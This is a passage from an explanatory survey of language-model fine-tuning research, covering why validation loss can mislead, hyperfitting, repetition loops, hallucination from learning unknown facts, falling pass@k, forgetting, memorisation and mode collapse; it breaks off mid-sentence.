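*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. The first step was supervised fine-tuning for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. Validation loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but further epochs improved both human ratings and the scores from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's rankings of answers. OpenAI therefore chose the final fine-tuned checkpoint by its reward score on held-out prompts.

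Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers. As training went on, the model's perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but the quality of its answers, as graded by ChatGPT, also rose. They saw similar trends in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. Because they had no automatic measure they trusted, they picked checkpoints by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

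*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for 15 epochs and had a stronger model judge each checkpoint's answers to 100 held-out prompts. The checkpoint that did best in this test, from epoch 11, won 29.77% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while another, apparently the one with the lowest held-out loss, won 16.5%.

Validation loss can rise while answers improve, probably partly because an instruction has many good answers and the validation set contains only one. As a model settles into its own style, it gives other people's exact wording a lower probability, even if its own answers are getting better. Only 400 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange, so some of the rise in perplexity may just reflect a move away from that site's style.

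### Greedy decoding and repetition

In greedy decoding, a model always writes the most probable next token, so it gives the same output every time for a given prompt. Base models decoded this way often get stuck in loops. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. Asked to continue a story about a family holiday, TinyLlama kept repeating "He had to tell her he was going to be a dad".

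*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) studied why loops last by putting repeated copies of a sentence in a model's context and measuring the probability of another copy. Each repetition made the next one more likely, until the probability levelled off. The paper suggests that models learn to take a shortcut when the recent text matches something earlier, and copy whatever came next. If another copy has a 90% chance each time, a model that samples at random has a 65% chance of escaping within ten sentences, while one that decodes greedily never escapes. Validation loss does little to detect looping because it is computed on human text, which rarely loops.

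Researchers disagree about why models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) distinguishes explanations based on repetition in the training text from those based on copying mechanisms inside the trained network. Carlsson and colleagues found that an image model also produces repetitive patterns under greedy decoding, which they take as strong evidence against language being the cause. But images also contain plenty of repetition, such as large areas of one colour, so repetitive training data could still be the cause.

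Looping has become less common in chatbots. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found little of it in several instruction-tuned models, but reports that severe looping has returned in reasoning models, which learn from examples full of backtracking.

### The hyperfitting experiment

Carlsson and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on the same 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. They went through the passages 20 times, with a very low learning rate and no weight decay, until the training loss was close to zero. They call this hyperfitting. Validation loss never improved.

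They then gave the models the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, BBC News and a fiction collection, and each model wrote the next 224 tokens by greedy decoding. Three people compared each continuation with the real one. The table shows how often they preferred the model's version or rated the two equal. It also shows the type-token ratio (the number of different tokens divided by the total) over the last 96 tokens. The human texts had a ratio of 73.8%.

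| Model | Perplexity on the opening, before → after | Preferred or equal, before → after | Type-token ratio, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 245 → 467 | 4.9% → 34.3% | 17.0% → 60.0% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 34 → 545 | 17.1% → 45.2% | 32.2% → 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36 → 389 | 25.6% → 42.9% | 34.5% → 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 29 → 255 | 34.4% → 52.4% | 50.6% → 61.6% |

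Perplexity got much worse for every model, but people liked the writing much more. Ties count in the model's favour, so a perfect imitation of the human authors would score at least 50%. The largest model's 52.4% therefore does not mean that it wrote better than they did.

Greedy decoding is also a weak baseline, since developers normally avoid loops by sampling. With a standard sampling method, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 38.5%, which reduces hyperfitting's advantage from 17 percentage points to about 4. On shorter texts, where the model wrote only 96 tokens, the hyperfitted model and the original with sampling both scored about 50%. For TinyLlama, hyperfitting still beat sampling by 13 points on the longer texts. Hyperfitting therefore mostly fixes loops, which sampling also reduces, and it helps most with weak models and longer passages.

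### Checks against copying

A model that has memorised 2,000 passages might recite them. Carlsson and colleagues tested this by adding a filter. If the last five tokens appeared in the training passages, the filter blocked the token that followed them there. Human ratings barely changed. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they fell from 42.9% to 41.2%.

Without the filter, fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training passages. One text, from DeepSeek, shared a run of 40 tokens. Hyperfitted models sometimes reproduce training text, but far too rarely to explain the ratings.

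The training passages also determine surprisingly little of what the model learns. Carlsson and colleagues hyperfitted Llama on the same passages in different orders, in one case swapping only two of them. The most probable next token differed between the resulting models about 30% of the time. They also trained TinyLlama on fewer passages with the same number of updates, and its type-token ratio stayed above 50% until only eight passages remained.

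The kind of training text did matter. Llama's average rating was 40.7% after training on fiction, 50.9% after Wikipedia and 66.3% after news. The model trained on news was best even at continuing fiction.

Hyperfitting caused some loss of knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on MMLU fell from 66.6% to 60.2%, while DeepSeek's fell by only one point. The human ratings measured preference, not accuracy. One published sample from the hyperfitted Llama gives 1805 as the year the states ratified the US Constitution's Twelfth Amendment, but they ratified it in 1804. The original model's version was no more reliable. It describes the politician John Breckinridge, who died in 1806, fighting in the War of 1812.

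### Sharper predictions and a new ranking

Hyperfitted models have poor perplexity because their predictions are extremely confident. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, hyperfitting raised the average probability of the top token from 48% to 74% and cut the entropy of the predictions by more than half. In one news text, the word after "Manchester" was "City". Both versions ranked "United" first, but the original gave "City" a probability of 21% and the hyperfitted one gave it 2%, so the loss on that word rose from 1.56 to 3.91 nats.

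Hyperfitting must change how the model ranks tokens, because greater confidence alone cannot explain the better writing. Developers can make any model more confident by lowering its temperature, a setting that divides all the token scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. This never changes which token ranks first, so it has no effect on greedy decoding. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that training to a very low loss teaches a model to rank good tokens at the top. A correct token with a probability above 0.5 must rank first, whereas at a higher loss, bad tokens can rank above it.

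Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, confirmed that hyperfitting changes how a model ranks tokens. They hyperfitted TinyLlama and checked how the original model had ranked each token the hyperfitted model chose. About 61% had ranked first, 26% had ranked second to tenth, and 13% had ranked lower. The share of repeated word pairs fell from 59% to 14%.

They also tested whether the model had just learned to favour certain tokens regardless of context. They took the 500 tokens whose ranking had improved most and raised the original model's scores for them by a fixed amount. This made repetition worse for every amount they tried, so the new ranking must depend on context.

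The benefit varied between models. Full hyperfitting of Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced repeated word pairs only from 66% to 65%, while training small add-on weights in just its last five layers reduced them to 21%. On TinyLlama, the add-on weights worked less well than full hyperfitting. The benefit also does not depend on reaching near-zero training loss. In one set of runs lasting 260 epochs, the type-token ratio nearly doubled within 20 epochs and typically peaked between epochs 80 and 140.

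### Reasoning examples

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* found a similar pattern when models were fine-tuned on long worked solutions. Every run in the main comparison had 51,200 updates, but the number of examples and passes over them varied. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on two mathematics competitions and the science questions of GPQA after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600. With more passes, validation loss increased and the model's predictions became more confident, but its accuracy improved.

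Much of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers, since an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Models trained for one epoch completed only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. In shorter runs of 6,400 updates, training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that the model was learning how to lay out a solution more than the mathematics in it. Olmo3-7B's gains levelled off once it could predict nearly every training token, while the smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 8 epochs and then got much worse.

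Rising validation loss can still be a useful warning if more training will follow. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that extra epochs of fine-tuning kept improving a model's immediate scores, but that models with higher validation loss gained less from later reinforcement learning. The model that scored best after fine-tuning was usually not the best after reinforcement learning. *EvoLM* also found smaller gains from reinforcement learning after many epochs of fine-tuning.

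### Mean loss against median loss

Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, tested whether median loss tracks quality better than mean loss. In their first experiment, they invented 120 facts about fictional places and things and wrote 30 questions about each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for 12 epochs on 20 of the questions about each fact and tested it on the other 10.

| | Epoch 4 | Epoch 12 |
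|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.216 | 0.346 |
| Median loss | 0.00094 | 0.00010 |
| 95th percentile of loss | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 84.8% |

The mean loss rose by 60%, while accuracy fell by only three percentage points. Many of the largest losses came from fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model predicted a question mark in place of the answer. It could answer questions about the same facts when they were asked in a different form.

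Across all 12 epochs, the median loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the error rate, compared with 0.27 for the mean. The median's high correlation owes a lot to the first few epochs, when loss and errors both fell quickly. But the median would have been the worse guide to when to stop, because it was lowest at epoch 12, while the mean was lowest at epoch 4, the most accurate checkpoint. After epoch 4, accuracy slipped, but the median kept falling and the mean rose enough to overstate the decline.

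The second experiment is stronger evidence for the median. It used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. Guo and colleagues trained a teacher with 34 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and then trained students of the same size. Some students learned from all the teacher's probabilities, and others only from those of its top 40, 15 or 5 tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 200 story continuations from each model from 1 to 5.

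| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student had the worst mean loss and the best score. It learned nothing about tokens outside the teacher's top five except that they were unlikely, so its loss was very high whenever a real story used one. Its loss exceeded 10 nats on 2.9% of tokens, compared with 0.4% for the teacher. It did better than the teacher on ordinary tokens.

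The differences in quality were small. The top-5 student beat the student that learned from all tokens by a statistically significant 0.145 points, but its lead over the teacher was not significant. All the models used the same sampling settings. Training on the top five tokens makes unusual words rarer, much as stricter sampling would, so the teacher might have done just as well with stricter settings.

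Across 15 checkpoints of the teacher and students, the judge's scores correlated at −0.94 with median loss but only −0.22 with mean loss. Among 18 checkpoints trained in the ordinary way that differed only in size, learning rate and length of training, both correlations were about −0.98. The mean therefore predicted the judge's scores well until the training method changed how losses were spread between common and rare tokens. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and 95th percentile alongside the mean, and investigating further when these measures rank models differently.

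### Variety, conversations and larger models

Neither the hyperfitting study nor Guo's measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The type-token ratio measures variety only within a single text. Carlsson and colleagues also compared texts with each other and found that the hyperfitted models' texts differed from one another about as much, on average, as the original models' texts did, but each text had a different opening. They note that a hyperfitted model's predictions have so little entropy that it could give nearly the same output every time, even with ordinary sampling. That would be a serious drawback for someone who wants ten different story ideas.

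The texts were also short. Carlsson's longest were 256 tokens, including the opening, and Guo's stories were 192 tokens long, so neither study shows whether a model stays coherent over a long conversation.

Guo's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and Carlsson's had 70 billion. InstructGPT and LIMA suggest that validation loss can also mislead in large models, but they do not suggest that hyperfitting would help a modern chatbot, which has already had extensive post-training. Before hyperfitting, DeepSeek's chat model had a type-token ratio of 56.2%, compared with 32.2% for the base model. Hyperfitting raised the chat model's ratio to 63.3%, a much smaller gain. Carlsson and colleagues did not report human ratings of the chat model's writing.

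## Fine-tuning to very low training loss: cases where answers get worse

People liked the writing of hyperfitted models, but they were rating one short text at a time. Researchers who checked facts, sampled many answers or tested unrelated skills found that long fine-tuning can also do harm, only some of which shows up in validation loss.

### False answers after learning new facts

Fine-tuning examples often contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Some researchers suspected that training on such facts teaches a model to make up answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S with short factual questions, such as where a person was born or who founded a company.

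To find out what the base model already knew, the study collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts. If none was right, the study counted the fact as unknown. It then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions and answers for 50 epochs, by which time the model got every training question right. The share of unknown facts varied between runs.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and then fell as it learned the rest.

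| Training facts | Test questions | Accuracy at the best checkpoint | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half unknown | All | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | All | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| All unknown | Those the base model reliably got right | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| All partly known | All | 43.6% | 43.2% |

The overall scores are low because the base model couldn't answer about a third of the questions. The last row is for facts that the base model got right with some prompts but not others. Training on those facts for 50 epochs did almost no harm.

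Early stopping avoided nearly all the damage from the unknown facts. At the best checkpoint, models trained on data that included the unknown facts did about as well as models trained on the same data without them. Gekhman and colleagues chose that checkpoint by the accuracy of the models' answers to held-out questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether validation loss would also have indicated when to stop.

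They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". After 50 epochs, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 21% of all the questions wrong, compared with 61% for the model trained on the real answers, but it also got fewer right, about 34% compared with 39%.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested them on other facts that the base models had known well. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on these other facts reached 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known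 facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

Their remedy is self-distillation. They fine-tune the model on known facts for one epoch, save a copy, and continue on all the data with the loss

cross-entropy + KL(copy's predictions ‖ model's predictions).

This reduced the drop from 15 percentage points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. A penalty on changes to the weights themselves helped much less.

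### Why new facts damage old ones

One theory is that the model learns a habit of answering whether or not it knows. A second is that new facts use up limited storage. Kaplan and colleagues favour a third, that learning about one thing alters what the model has stored about similar things. To test this, they taught the model 10,000 invented facts placing made-up towns in real countries. Some towns had names built from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena", some had random codes, and others had a mixture. The table shows how similar the base model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities, and how much accuracy on real places fell.

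| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million facts, the fall was 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes. This is strong evidence against a general shortage of storage. The habit theory is harder to rule out, because a model could learn to make up answers only about places whose names look like codes. Similarity may not fully explain the fall either. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

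The harm was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the model got 79.5% of known facts right, compared with 82.0% for the base model and a peak of 86.9% across the runs. Self-distillation ended at 85.2%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites other studies that found more false statements after training on unknown facts, both in long answers and in instruction data.

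Early stopping may not always prevent fine-tuning from damaging what a model already knows. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged the model's knowledge of people from pretraining, while it learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data only partly solved the problem. The study measured the model's loss on facts about both groups. Loss can therefore reveal this kind of damage, but only if the held-out text includes the facts at risk.

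### Why more confidence can mean fewer problems solved

The cross-entropy loss on a training answer keeps falling until the model gives that answer a probability of 1. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 still lowers the loss by 0.095 nats. A large model that trains on a small dataset several times can get close to 1 on every example, whether it has learned to solve the problems or just memorised the answers. It then tends to give one answer a very high probability on new problems too, and that answer is often wrong.

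In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, with answers but no working. They then measured its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, on 500 other problems.

| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
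| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The last checkpoint scored best when the model gave one answer per problem and worst when it gave 256. In a 70-billion-parameter model, pass@256 (the share of problems for which at least one of 256 answers is correct) fell from 68.8% to 44.2%.

This can't happen with a single problem. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises whenever p does. Across many problems, pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls, because p may rise on some problems and fall on others. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard:

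| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| p on easy problems | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| p on hard problems | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| pass@1 | 16% | 30% |
| pass@100 | 93% | 55% |
| Mean loss on the correct answer (nats) | 2.56 | 3.71 |

With 100 attempts, the model was already almost certain to solve the easy problems, so a higher chance of success on each attempt adds almost nothing. The hard problems go from probably solved to probably unsolved.

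Validation loss also rises, because of the hard problems. The rise is a useful warning for a developer who samples 100 answers, but misleading for one who wants a single answer. Chen and colleagues found the decline by sampling, but validation loss would probably have risen in their experiment too, since each problem had one short answer. Validation loss is a weaker guide when a model writes out its reasoning, because the loss then also depends on the exact wording of one worked solution.

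### A loss that limits confidence

Chen and colleagues propose replacing −ln p with

−ln(1 − (1 − p)^N),

where p is the probability of the training answer and N is the number of answers the developer plans to sample. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the training answer turns up at least once in N attempts. When N is 1, this is ordinary cross-entropy. When N is larger, an example stops affecting the weights once the model is likely to find its answer within N attempts. For N = 256, an example with p = 0.001 has 88% of its usual effect on an update. At p = 0.01 it has 21%, and at p = 0.05 almost none.

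Pass@k was highest when the model was trained for a number of attempts, N, close to k. A model trained for many attempts did worse when given only one.

The problem was much milder when the model learned to write out its reasoning. With cross-entropy, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then slipped to 60.9% after five. An approximate version of the new loss reached 64.3% after five epochs, but its pass@1 was 7.8%, compared with 9.9% for cross-entropy. The approximation requires the model to write many solutions during training. By the paper's estimate, writing them takes about ten times as much compute as the update.

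Chen and colleagues also tried a version for formal proofs, where a program checks each step. It raised the success rate on theorems from Lean's mathematics library only slightly, from 55.6% to 56.5% at best. Five models trained with different values of N together proved 62.2%, compared with 57.0% for the ordinary model with the same total number of attempts.

### Replications and exceptions

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found the same decline in two small models that wrote out their working. Over ten epochs of fine-tuning on mathematics, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. In 100 sampled solutions to each problem, later checkpoints produced fewer different answers and fewer different sequences of arithmetic steps.

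Their remedy was to average the weights of the latest checkpoint with those of the checkpoint after the first epoch. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1. Raising the sampling temperature instead made answers more varied but individually worse.

The decline did not appear with every dataset. Dang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for five epochs on 114,000 long solutions in mathematics, science and programming. Its answers became less varied, but pass@k kept rising, though more slowly.

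Evidence about reinforcement learning is mixed. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77% after the fifth epoch, while pass@1 on new problems stayed at about 72% and pass@k fell for large k. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared pass@5 and pass@10 before and after reinforcement learning and found no consistent decline, but it could have missed a decline that appears only with many more attempts.

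### Forgetting skills outside the training data

A model can keep improving at its fine-tuning task while losing skills that the training data does not cover. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on four business tasks, with 5,000 examples each, for one, two, four or eight epochs. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every case, and on the harder tasks it was 40% to 120% higher after eight. An AI judge rated the answers after eight epochs at least as good as those after two.

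The models were also tested on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Scores fell with more epochs in about half the cases. In the worst case reported, a Qwen3-8B model trained on customer support scored 73% after two epochs and 34% after eight.

O'Neill and colleagues say that most of this decline comes from doing any fine-tuning, and that extra epochs only add to it. The customer support model doesn't fit this pattern. Its score fell from the original model's 78% or so by about 5 percentage points in the first two epochs, then by another 39 in the next six.

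A developer who followed validation loss would have stopped at two epochs and avoided most of that damage, but only by luck. The validation examples came from the business task, so the loss on them does not directly measure other skills. Two eight-epoch runs on the same task, one with a constant learning rate and one with a falling rate, ended with nearly equal validation losses of 0.13 and 0.14, but their IFEval scores were 15% and 39%.

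In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with SFT had forgotten much more. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language model experiments.

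How much a model forgets seems to depend more on the training text than on the method. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT on answers written by a model trained with reinforcement learning, the resulting model forgot no more than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Human or third-party answers can be very different from anything the model would have written, so learning them changes its behaviour more. Validation loss cannot measure that change, because it compares the model with the example answers. But a developer can compute the model's divergence from the original during fine-tuning, without testing old skills.

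*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that SFT damaged the internal circuits behind older abilities more than reinforcement learning did, although models learned the new task faster with SFT. It adds that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting.

### Reciting the training text

Memorisation is a problem when fine-tuning data contains private or copyrighted text. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. After each epoch, they gave each model 12 to 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly.

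Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity or task performance reached its best value. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would therefore have been too late to prevent it. This is possible because a model can memorise some passages while still learning general patterns that help it predict others, and validation loss measures only how well it learns the general patterns.

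Slack and Al Moubayed found that partial copying was an earlier sign of memorisation. They measured how many of the sequences of four, five and six tokens in the real continuation also appeared in the model's continuation. A 20-token passage contains 48 such sequences. If the model gets only the first ten tokens right, 18 of them match, for a score of 37.5%. Passages that the model later reproduced in full usually had high scores an epoch earlier. Stopping training when the average score passed 20% reduced memorisation with little loss of performance. Adding a penalty for this kind of copying to the training loss reduced memorisation by up to 40%.

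Validation loss is sometimes more informative. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models repeatedly trained on invented documents memorised them word for word, and loss on other invented documents fell and then rose. The rise began well before the strongest models had memorised every document, so it would have been a useful warning of wholesale memorisation. But a developer who can't allow even one private passage to leak needs to test directly whether the model recites training text.

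### When extra epochs help and when they hurt

The number of epochs by itself is a poor predictor of whether answers get worse. In Gekhman's experiments, 50 epochs of training lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points with partly known facts and by 11.7 with unknown ones. Chen's pass@256 was already falling after two epochs, while the reasoning models in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* improved with as many as 32 epochs.

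The training data makes the biggest difference to factual accuracy. The clearest evidence is Kaplan's control run, in which the damage disappeared when the data contained no unknown facts. In other studies, much of the benefit of extra epochs came from learning a style of answer, avoiding loops or finishing a long solution, none of which requires memorising new facts.

The same checkpoint can rank best or worst depending on how many answers the developer samples per prompt. LIMA and the hyperfitting study judged one answer per prompt, so they could not have detected a fall in pass@k. Fine-tuning on the long reasoning examples may be less likely to lower pass@k, as Dang's results suggest, because those examples leave the model more ways to reach the right answer.

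The choice of test explains most of the remaining disagreement. O'Neill's customer support model was no worse at its own task after eight epochs, and a company that used it only for that task might reasonably prefer that checkpoint. If the company later changed the model's instructions, the two-epoch model would probably be better. Training on new examples is often better than either. In all 12 comparisons, replacing repeated examples with new ones, such as training once on 10,000 examples instead of twice on 5,000, lowered validation loss, by 16% on average.

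## Mode collapse: how it arises and how it is measured

Repeated training on a small dataset can make a model's answers less varied, as the fall in pass@k showed. But models also lose variety during ordinary post-training on millions of different examples, while their loss, reward and ratings all improve.

### From image generators to language models

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. The first network does well whenever an image passes as real, so it can succeed by making a few convincing images over and over. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and the output of such a network has collapsed onto a few of these peaks.

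*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) applied the term to text-davinci-002, an instruction-following OpenAI model. When asked "are bugs real?", the model nearly always produced a reply that there was no one answer, and the tokens it generated often had probabilities above 99%. When janus changed a sentence in the middle of the reply, the model usually still produced almost the same ending. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured one number, usually 97, 33 or 42, whereas the base model's choices were fairly even.

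Raising the temperature didn't help. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense. To see why, suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives its most likely token a probability of 99%, ten good alternatives a combined 0.9%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens the remaining 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the good alternatives rise to only 3.6%, while the nonsensical tokens rise to about 85%.

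In the original post, janus attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences grades the outputs, and the title ended with "due to RLHF". Several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI hadn't trained this model with RLHF, and janus added a correction at the top. According to a follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The follow-up found more collapse in this model than in OpenAI's RLHF model, and higher entropy in some RLHF models than in base models. Janus's observations still stand, but they are evidence about supervised fine-tuning.

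### How supervised fine-tuning narrows answers

SFT minimises cross-entropy on example answers, so the model with the lowest possible expected loss reproduces the distribution of those answers. If the examples vary less than what people would write, that model is a collapsed one. Developers can easily create such a dataset by keeping only the highest-rated answers, or by having one or two stronger models write them all.

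Suppose people give ten equally common answers to a question, but the model that wrote the SFT examples uses only two of them, equally often. A base model that matches the human distribution has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, on these examples. Fine-tuning can reduce this to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, by removing the other eight answers. Validation loss falls by the same amount if the held-out examples came from the same source. The developer would have to measure the loss on human answers to detect the problem, because cross-entropy rises when the model assigns very low probability to answers that people give.

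### The optimum in reinforcement learning

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, the training program tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, restate the standard result for the best possible π:

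π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With this definition of π\*, the quantity to maximise equals β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). Since KL divergence is never negative, the maximum is at π = π\*.

Suppose the starting model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the reward model scores the first answer 0.1 higher. If β is 0.05, the odds in favour of the first answer grow by a factor of exp(0.1/0.05), or 7.4, from 1.5 to 11.1. This raises its probability to about 92%. With a β of 0.5, the probability would reach only 65%, and with 0.01 it would exceed 99.99%. A small difference in reward can therefore remove most of the variety if the penalty is weak. If the two answers had the same reward, they would stay at 60% and 40%.

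The penalty offers limited protection because this KL divergence averages over the model's own answers, so answers the model has stopped giving add nothing to it. Complete collapse onto the 60% answer gives a divergence of −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats, which reduces the reward by only 0.026 at a β of 0.05. Reversing the direction of the divergence doesn't fully solve the problem either. Skobelev and colleagues cite work showing that common combinations of reward and penalty have concentrated optima in both directions.

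Many developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO fits a model of the same form as π\*, so small preferences can have the same effect.

The metrics developers watch during this training can all look good. In the 60–40 example with a β of 0.05, the average reward rises by 0.032 and the penalty is only 0.013. The reward model scores one answer at a time, so the average reward doesn't depend on whether the answers resemble each other. Developers can also monitor the KL divergence, here 0.26 nats, but it doesn't show whether the model has dropped good answers or bad ones.

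### Measures of variety

Researchers detect mode collapse by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them. The simplest measures, such as the type-token ratio, count distinct words or short sequences of words. These measures require little computation, but they can miss repetition when a model expresses the same idea in different words.

Measures of semantic similarity are meant to compare the meanings of answers. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists is close to 1 if the answers are about the same thing in much the same way. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. The Vendi score, calculated from the same similarities, estimates the effective number of different answers. For 16 answers, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are all completely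 dissimilar.

Collision probability is the chance that two independent samples match. If answer y has probability p(y), it is

C = Σ p(y)²,

and 1/C is the number of equally likely answers that would match equally often. At 60% and 40%, C is 0.52, equivalent to 1.9 answers. At 92% and 8%, C is 0.85, equivalent to 1.2. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of the population it should represent. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion, or too much variety. Here the ratio is 1.6. Two essays almost never match word for word, so for long answers they replace exact matches with average similarity.

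Measures of distinct wording and semantic diversity can move in opposite directions, so relying on only one can be misleading. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured stories by the open model Olmo 3 before and after post-training for reasoning. The score for distinct wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

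### Typicality bias in human ratings

When two answers are equally good, people may still prefer the more conventional one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to psychological findings that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

r(y) = true quality + α × ln π₀(y),

using the starting model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is. In the KL-penalised optimum, this raises π₀(y) to the power

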